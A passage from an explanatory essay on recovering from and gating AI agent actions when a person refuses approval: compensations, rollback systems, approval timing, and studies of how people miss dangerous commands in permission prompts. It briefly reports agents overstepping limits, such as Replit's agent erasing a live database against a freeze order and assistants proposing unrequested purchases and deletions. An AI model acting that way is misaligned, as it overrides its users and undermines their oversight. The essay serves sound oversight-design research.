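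A compensation can also fail. Korth and colleagues require it to finish once it has started, but a hotel's booking system may be down, or the free cancellation period may have ended. Mohammadi and colleagues made compensations fail 30 percent of the time, and 43 of 600 Atomix runs left something behind. Atomix correctly identified all 43. In a comparison without its labels for residue, it reported all 600 runs as clean, although 36 were not. A person who refuses a trip therefore needs to see whether the cancellations worked, not just that the software recorded the refusal.

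### The output commit problem

Researchers studying crash recovery found that some effects can't be undone long before language-model agents existed. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002) defines the outside world as all input and output devices that cannot roll back, such as a printer. A system can return to a checkpoint from before it printed a page, but the page is still in the tray. If the system then takes a different course, the page does not match its records.

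Before releasing any output, the system must make sure it will never need to return to an earlier state. This is the output commit problem, and solving it usually delays the output, because the system must first save enough information to recover.

One method is to log every unpredictable event and replay the events in their original order after a crash. The system then returns to the state in which it printed the page, and its records match the printed page again. This is the right result after a crash, but a person who refuses a trip wants the page never to have existed, and replaying a log can't undo the printing.

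Restoring the agent can make the refusal harder to carry out. Suppose the software returns the trip agent to its 09:00 checkpoint. The hotel reservation still exists, but the agent has lost its record of it, including the confirmation number it needs to cancel. It might also book a second room, as restored agents often did in tests. The software should therefore cancel the reservation before restoring the agent, or keep confirmation numbers where a restore won't erase them.

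### The residue of the refused trip

The residue has a part with a price and a part without one. For each step i, let L<sub>i</sub> be the loss that remains after the attempt to undo it, and U<sub>i</sub> the cost of that attempt. The priced part is the sum over all the steps:

R = Σ (L<sub>i</sub> + U<sub>i</sub>)

Everything without a price goes in a separate list. If every compensation succeeds, the refused trip comes out as follows.

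| Step | Attempt to undo it | Loss left (L) | Cost of undoing (U) | Left without a price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare lookup | None | €0 | €0 | The travel sites know the route, dates and party size |
| Flight hold | Release it | €0 | €0 | The airline could not sell the seats for almost two hours |
| Hotel reservation | Cancel it | €0 | €60 | The hotel could not sell the room for almost two hours |
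| Message to the guests | Send a correction | €0 | €0 | The guests know the proposed dates |
| Access token | Revoke it | €0 | €0 | The agent keeps anything it copied from the account |

The total is 60 euros and five unpriced items. Inventing prices for those items would produce a single figure, but it would sometimes hide the most important part. If the trip was a surprise for one of the guests, the user would probably mind the sent message more than the loss of 60 euros.

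Undoing a step is not always worthwhile. If the agent has paid 5 euros to reserve train seats and the railway charges 8 euros to cancel, the user loses less by keeping the reservation. Software that automatically compensates for every step would cancel anyway and pay the 8 euros.

### When others act on the plan

The table's figures hold only if nobody acted on the message. Suppose that at 10:30 one guest asks a colleague to swap shifts and buys a non-refundable train ticket to the airport for 45 euros. The priced residue rises from 60 to 105 euros, of which the user who refused pays 60 and the guest pays 45.

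In Korth and colleagues' terms, the guest's purchase is a dependent transaction, because the guest read a provisional result and acted on it. A database could abort such a transaction, but the agent has no authority over the guest's ticket or working hours. It can only send a correction, which may prevent further purchases but doesn't reverse this one. The colleague may also have changed plans and will not receive the correction, because the agent doesn't know about them.

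This part of the residue grows while the approval request waits. As an illustration, suppose there are five guests, and each has a 10 percent chance per hour of buying such a ticket. After t hours, the expected loss in euros is

5 × 45 × (1 − 0.9<sup>t</sup>)

At 11:00, an hour and three quarters after the message, the expected loss is about 38 euros. If the approver doesn't respond until 09:15 the next morning, it is about 207 euros. The hotel's fee stays at 60 euros.

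The software should therefore correct the message first, whatever order the saga prescribes. A better-worded message would also help, because guests who read "please don't book anything until I confirm" are less likely to buy tickets than those who read "we're going on 8 May".

The developer can avoid the growing loss by asking for approval before the message goes out, but then the approver has to decide without knowing who can come.

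### How well do recovery methods work?

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery methods on online-shop customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The agent used GPT-4.1, and the software made some of its tool calls go wrong. A tool might fail before doing anything, or act and then lose its reply. A request might arrive twice or time out, and a compensation might fail. A clean success meant completing the task without leaving residue or duplicate effects.

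| Method | No faults | 10% of calls fail | 30% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Try-Confirm/Cancel | 60% | 40% | 3% |
| Compensation | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 60% | 33% | 3% |
| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% |

The no-fault column covers only 10 tasks, while the others cover 30, which probably explains why Atomix seems to do better with some faults than with none. At the highest fault rate, Atomix succeeded in 17 of the 30 tasks and checkpoint replay in 16, a statistical tie. They also tied in a larger series of 114 runs at a 10 percent fault rate.

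Checkpoint replay did much worse when the work ended with an irreversible message, which it could send twice. In a simulation where four agents changed shared orders and then sent confirmations, 25 percent of checkpoint replay's runs were clean at the highest fault rate, compared with 65 percent of Atomix's.

The other methods' near-zero scores depend partly on the test. On web-browsing tasks with the same 30 percent fault rate, locks with a log and rollback scored 48 percent, close to Atomix's 57 percent. When faults on the shop tasks came in bursts, at an overall rate of about 12 percent, an agent with no protection succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for Atomix.

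These tests measured recovery from faults, and none involved a person refusing anything. After a fault, the customer still wants the order changed, so a good method has to finish the job. A saga that cancelled every earlier step and then stopped would fail the test, even though that is what someone who refuses a trip wants. Compensation's 7 percent is therefore little evidence against using it after a refusal. Checkpoint replay's high score doesn't support using it after a refusal either, because it succeeds by trying again.

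### What undo systems for agents can restore

Few agent systems offer rollback, which Ding and colleagues call "the rarest capability". Several from 2025 and 2026 do, but they restore different things.

SagaLLM is the closest match to the trip. Its main example is a journey from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a budget of 5,000 dollars. The software makes five bookings in order, and if one fails, it cancels the earlier ones and replans the affected part. It stores the confirmation numbers, cancellation policies and deadlines it needs for this outside the model's conversation, because the model might lose track of them there. Chang and Geng describe the result of a failure as a return to the original state, but their list of compensations includes cancelling a flight "with applicable fees", so the traveller still loses any cancellation fees.

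The user in this example chooses a final itinerary before the first booking. A refusal then leaves nothing to cancel, and the saga handles only later failures. Chang and Geng also tested the system on planning problems rather than real bookings. In one, a family has to reschedule Thanksgiving dinner because the father's flight will land three hours late. Claude 3.7 alone produced a schedule that left the turkey unattended in the oven. SagaLLM returns everyone to their last saved position in the plan and reschedules from there. This tests whether software can keep track of constraints, but not whether an airline will accept a cancellation.

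*AgentGit* (Li, Ping and colleagues, 2025) builds on LangGraph and borrows its approach from Git, the software programmers use to save and compare versions of their code. AgentGit restores the conversation, the record of tool calls, environment variables (settings that programs read) and the model's intermediate reasoning. An agent can return to an earlier point and start a new branch without losing the old one.

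Branching in AgentGit is mainly useful for trying alternatives. In the main test, agents searched for research papers and then wrote an introduction, an analysis and a discussion. Comparing two kinds of prompt for each text gives eight possible reports. Producing all eight takes 32 steps if each starts from the beginning, or 15 with branching. The test had no bookings or messages to undo. If the trip agent returned to 09:00 in AgentGit, the hotel reservation would remain, but the old branch would still contain the confirmation number, which the software could use to cancel.

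Other systems manage what an agent remembers. *Git Context Controller* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) stores an agent's working notes as files with a version history, and *ChronoMem* (2026) applies version control and rollback to an agent's long-term memory. Memory can matter after a refusal because, as Ding and colleagues warn, a stored preference can silently set the details of a later tool call. If the trip agent has noted that the group is going to Porto in May, it might still use that note when someone asks for restaurant suggestions. Rolling back the agent's memory would remove the note but would not change what the guests remember.

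*AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and environment together, so that the agent doesn't remember files that no longer exist or find files it has no memory of creating. It also carries information about earlier attempts back to the checkpoint, so after a refusal the agent could start again knowing what the person rejected. Among the related systems it describes, DeltaBox restores the files and running programs in an agent's sandbox. WebRollback reverses navigation in a browser, but going back to the page before a booking form doesn't cancel a booking that was already submitted.

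All of these except SagaLLM mainly restore the agent or its immediate surroundings. They could undo most of what a programming agent does in its own folder, but they would not undo the refused trip's effects on the airline, the hotel and the guests.

### The case for acting first

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) nevertheless argue in *GoEX* that agents should often act first and let people check the result, because it is often easier to see what a program did than to predict what it will do by reading it. An approver may well make a better decision after seeing a finished, reversible result than after seeing a proposed command.

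For this to work, Patil and colleagues say, the agent's action should have a working undo, and the software needs enough access to carry it out. The software usually has that access to a file system or a database, but not to someone else's email service. Where no undo exists, they say the developer should limit the possible damage in advance, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it. Patil and colleagues concede that checking the process is sometimes better than checking the result, as with an audit report.

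Their software offers two ways to undo a database change, and they differ in quality. It can keep the transaction open until the user decides, which guarantees a complete reversal but can make other users wait. Or it can make the change immediately and have the language model write a command to reverse it, after trying both on a small copy. This test can show that the command works when nobody else changes the data, but not what happens to a colleague's later changes.

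For web services, the software records which reversals have worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong "at most once". One mistake is acceptable with a calendar entry but may be too many with an action such as a bank transfer, so Patil and colleagues also let developers restrict the agent to actions whose reversals the developers guarantee.

The flight hold meets the conditions, since the agent can release it for free and it expires anyway. The hotel reservation arguably does too, because the fee is known and limited. If the user refuses one such trip in ten, cancellation fees average 6 euros per trip. Reserving early is worthwhile if it saves more than that, for instance by securing rooms that would otherwise sell out.

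The message to the guests doesn't meet the conditions, because nothing limits what they might spend before a correction arrives. Patil and colleagues list deleting a Slack message as an example of undo, but deletion works only if nobody has read the message.

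## How much does the human's decision control?

Patil and colleagues want people to judge results because results are easier to judge than proposals. But an agent with a result to show has usually committed more than an agent with only a plan, so a refusal prevents less. Whether easier judgment is worth this loss of control depends partly on what people do when an agent asks for approval.

### Asking early or late

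The trip agent could have asked the user at several points.

| When the agent asks | What the user can judge | What a refusal still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00, before the fare lookup | The destination, the dates and a rough price | Everything |
| 09:10, before the hotel reservation | Real fares | The reservation, the message, the stored token and the purchase |
| 09:25, before the purchase | The complete trip at 2,400 euros | The purchase |
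| After the purchase | The actual tickets | Nothing, though some bookings may be refundable |

Asking twice can be better than choosing one of these times. If the user refuses one trip in ten, reserving the hotel before approval costs an average of 6 euros per trip in cancellation fees. Suppose that in half of those refusals, the user doesn't want to travel that weekend at any price. A short question at 09:00 would catch those before the agent contacts the hotel, and the average would fall to 3 euros.

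People seem to prefer checking an agent's work partway through to checking it only at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 participants supervise agents and correct the agents' mistakes. In one condition, participants checked the work only at the end. In the other, a model scheduled intermediate checks to minimize the expected total time, including the time for each check and the time to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. Tasks took 13.54 percent less time with the intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

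Agents then made many more mistakes than current ones do, so the same model would now lead to fewer checks. The model also includes only the supervisor's time, not effects on other people. Even a reliable agent needs an early gate if its preparatory steps affect others, because the user can still refuse a perfectly planned trip.

### What people reject

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't show that they detect more danger in them. A user may reject a plan because it misses a requirement, uses the wrong software library or is too long. Most permission requests probably concern routine commands, which people should approve.

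To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while the automated check used in Claude Code's auto mode stopped 937 (89 percent). The check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped six that the check allowed. So both stopped 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

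The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study concerned dangerous commands. They worked in a test environment where mistakes couldn't damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than at work. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the check would have blocked. Anthropic developed the check and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The gap is probably too large for these limits to explain entirely, but the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

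Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Putting an approval gate before every preparatory step may therefore make the gate before the purchase less effective.

Inattention isn't always careless. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview-based account of how people oversee AI, participants adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some deliberately skipped checks on low-priority work. Others approved actions and asked for fixes while looking only at whether the final result worked. Checking only the result is risky when the agent's actions have effects outside it. For example, a reviewer can't tell from a correct itinerary that the agent has already written to the guests.

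An automated check can detect a destructive command, but it can't tell whether the user wants to go to Porto. It can therefore better replace a person checking for danger than one deciding what to do. Even when the concern is danger, Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on.

### Supervising an assistant for a day

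Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied more ordinary tasks. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and the assigned tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the tasks. They included buying a lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

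One group decided on every action. For a second group, a language model allowed eight actions automatically and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts approved |
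|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| Model sent some actions to the participant | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| Participant wrote rules first | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

Participants could have settled many of these decisions in advance with "allow" or "never" rules, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked.

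Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Users can extend a task, and all 31 participants in the third group who received a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved it. Other approvals are harder to explain. Before the day began, Yan had asked participants how they felt about similar actions. When participants in the third group had answered "never" but later faced a prompt, they approved the action in 24 of 56 cases. It's unclear from the study whether they had changed their minds or clicked carelessly.

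Participants had no real money or private messages at stake, and those who decided on every action spent only about eight seconds on each, on average. The third group's blocking rate was lower than the first group's by a statistically significant margin, but its difference from the second group's was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, although the results were similar without them. The approval rates are harder to compare because the third group received prompts only for categories they had set to "ask".

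Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that a gate is working. If the user in the trip example already knows that nobody should contact the guests before the dates are final, a "never" rule is safer than a prompt. It would have blocked the message at 09:15 without relying on the user's attention.

### Plans that users rarely change

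People may also accept plans without changing much. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested a plan mode for Excel with 24 spreadsheet users. Each participant completed one task with plan mode and a similar task with an agent that started editing immediately. The tasks included making a household budget and choosing a holiday from a table of destinations. In plan mode, the agent could read the workbook but not change it. It asked questions, presented a plan of up to seven steps and waited for the user to start it.

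Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan they received, and only two edited it directly. They had more influence through the agent's questions, answering 88 of 99. In plan mode, 44 percent of the requirements participants expressed were answers to these questions, and only 14 percent came after the agent had edited the workbook, compared with over 41 percent with the other agent. Plan mode therefore moved much of the discussion to before the agent edited the workbook.

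The finished workbooks were similar, and participants were about equally satisfied with them. Participants still preferred plan mode on most measures, and 14 said they liked being able to edit or rearrange the plan. Kumar and colleagues conclude that such controls can be valuable even when people don't use them. Unused controls may improve the experience, but they don't change what the agent does.

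The study was small, and its tasks took only about 15 minutes. The tutorial explained plan mode's special features, which may have made participants view it more favorably. More importantly, a user can easily change a workbook after seeing it, and seven participants said they liked the immediate agent because it made these changes easier or quicker. The study therefore can't show how useful a plan gate is when one of the first steps is harder to undo, such as a message to five guests.

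### Does finished work make approval more likely?

An approver who sees that the agent has found flights, reserved a hotel and told the guests may feel it is too late to refuse. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, by asking people to approve or refuse the same action after different amounts of preparation.

Preparation can change the right answer even for someone who feels no such pressure. Suppose the trip costs 2,400 euros and is worth 2,350 euros to the user. At 09:00, the user should refuse it. Once the agent has reserved the hotel, refusing costs 60 euros, while buying the trip leaves the user only 50 euros worse off, so the user should now approve it. The reservation in effect determines the right answer whenever the trip is worth between 2,340 and 2,400 euros to the user.

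Observations of programmers are consistent with people feeling some pressure to keep finished work, but they don't establish it. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers rejected only 10 percent of an agent's code changes and preferred to refine faulty changes rather than start again. That could be because the changes were mostly useful. On the other hand, *SWE-chat* (2026) found that only 59.4 percent of the code that agents wrote survived into the versions users saved. Agents rewrote some of the rest and users discarded some, so people clearly don't always keep finished work.

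Anchoring, in which an early suggestion pulls a later judgment towards it, may also influence the human's decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites earlier research in which people agreed more often with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own. An early plan could have this effect as much as a finished result.

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in business decisions, called escalation of commitment. One explanation is the sunk-cost effect, which *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* defines as a tendency to continue something because of the money, effort or time already invested in it. In the example, the agent's 25 minutes of work are a sunk cost, but the hotel fee is not, because the user can still avoid it by approving the trip.

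The amount spent and the amount finished usually rise together. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied them separately in two experiments and concluded that completion may matter more. *Too Close to Quit* (1998) repeated and extended this work with bank managers and students, and found a strong effect of completion but no typical sunk-cost effect. Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, used responses from 340 participants to argue that both influence decisions at once.

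These studies are only an analogy for an approval gate. Their participants were deciding whether to keep investing in a project, whereas someone approving an agent's request may have done none of the work and spent almost nothing. If the analogy holds, a progress bar showing "five of six steps complete" could encourage approval more than a note of how much the agent has cost. A developer could test this by showing the same trip with and without the bar. Showing users what they would lose by refusing would also help, because they wouldn't have to guess how much the agent has already done.

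### Tying an approval to an exact action

A careful decision controls little if the software can then do something else. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a programming service, erased a live database even though its user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes. According to *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, nobody had seen the exact database change before it ran. Under the principle taught in the slides, an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state, never a goal.

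In one of the lecture's examples, an agent publishes a make-up quiz. The approval names the course, quiz, student, and opening and closing times, and includes a digital fingerprint of the questions. It also records the preconditions that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished. The approval works once and expires after 15 minutes. Just before publishing, the software checks everything again. If anything has changed, it stops, and the agent has to prepare a new request.

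Online payments in Europe already follow a similar rule. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that the code a payer enters must be tied to the amount and the payee, and that changing either makes the code invalid. Agent software is often looser. The action could change after approval in four of the eight agent products and frameworks where Kodathala and colleagues could measure this.

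For the trip, an approval could fix the following details.

| Part of the approval | What the user approves | What the software checks before buying |
|---|---|---|
| Action and content | These flights and hotel nights for six named people | The order contains the same flights, nights and names |
| Recipient | The travel company | The payment goes to that company |
| Price | At most 2,400 euros | The current total is no higher |
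| Time limit | Until shortly before the flight hold expires | The limit has not passed |
| Preconditions | The hold and the reservation are in force, and nobody has bought the trip yet | The airline, the hotel and the travel account confirm this |

A check that the agent's action matches what the user approved has to cover every detail that matters to the user. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a design for browser agents that records the recipient and amount at approval and compares them with the request as it leaves the browser. If either differs, the software stops the request and asks the user again. This would catch a payment to the wrong company, but checking only those two values would miss a changed travel date at the same price.

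Checking too much can cause unnecessary prompts. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a commercial system that ties each permission to the exact action, the current version of the company's rules and a fingerprint of the system's state. If any of these changes, the permission no longer works. In the company's own tests, all 50,000 attempts to use a permission under outdated rules failed. But if the fingerprint for the trip included every fare on the travel site, the approval might become invalid within minutes, and the user would have to approve the trip again. Approving a maximum price avoids some of these prompts, since a fall to 2,380 euros doesn't require a new decision.

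Even after a perfect check, the price can rise in the short time before the purchase. The travel company can remove this risk by accepting the maximum price as part of the order and rejecting the order if the price is higher. Otherwise, the software can only keep the time between the check and the purchase short.

### One approval for a whole series

In the self-driving laboratory of *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, one approval covers a whole series of measurements, called a campaign. Approving every exact action would be tedious, so the agent chooses which sample to measure next within the approved limits.

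The team tested this with 28 wells (small sample containers), most of which contained different attempts to make a dye compound. Each measurement takes one injection from a well. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours. In that time, the agent submitted 13 wells for measurement and analysed 16 results. Over the whole test, software checks refused or deferred 12 of its requests, including three to measure a well that was already in the queue.

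Denying a campaign leaves only a draft, but a separate switch let the agent submit single injections to the instrument without campaign approval. Eleven of these ran before the researcher approved the campaign, and denying it would not have undone them.

The approved limit also changed outside the gate. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign's record. It did no harm, because the researcher wanted it and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But since the record could be changed without a new approval, the gate did not guarantee that the approved limit would stay in force.

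The limit can influence an agent's choices as well as stop it. The team later replayed the stored measurements in simulated campaigns with different limits. With tight limits, the agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. When it could measure all 28 wells, it went through them in sequence and reached the best one only at its 21st injection. The 28-well result comes from a single run, so the pattern is uncertain, but an approver who allows extra injections as a precaution may also change the agent's strategy.

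The trip's user could give a similar approval at 09:00, covering six people, 8 to 11 May, at most 2,400 euros and only reservations that are free to cancel. A refusal at that point would leave nothing to undo, and after an approval the agent could book without asking again. Approving in advance works well in the laboratory because injections are much alike and each typically uses only 0.2 microlitres of a sample. Two hotels at the same price can differ much more, and the user would give up the chance to reject the worse one.
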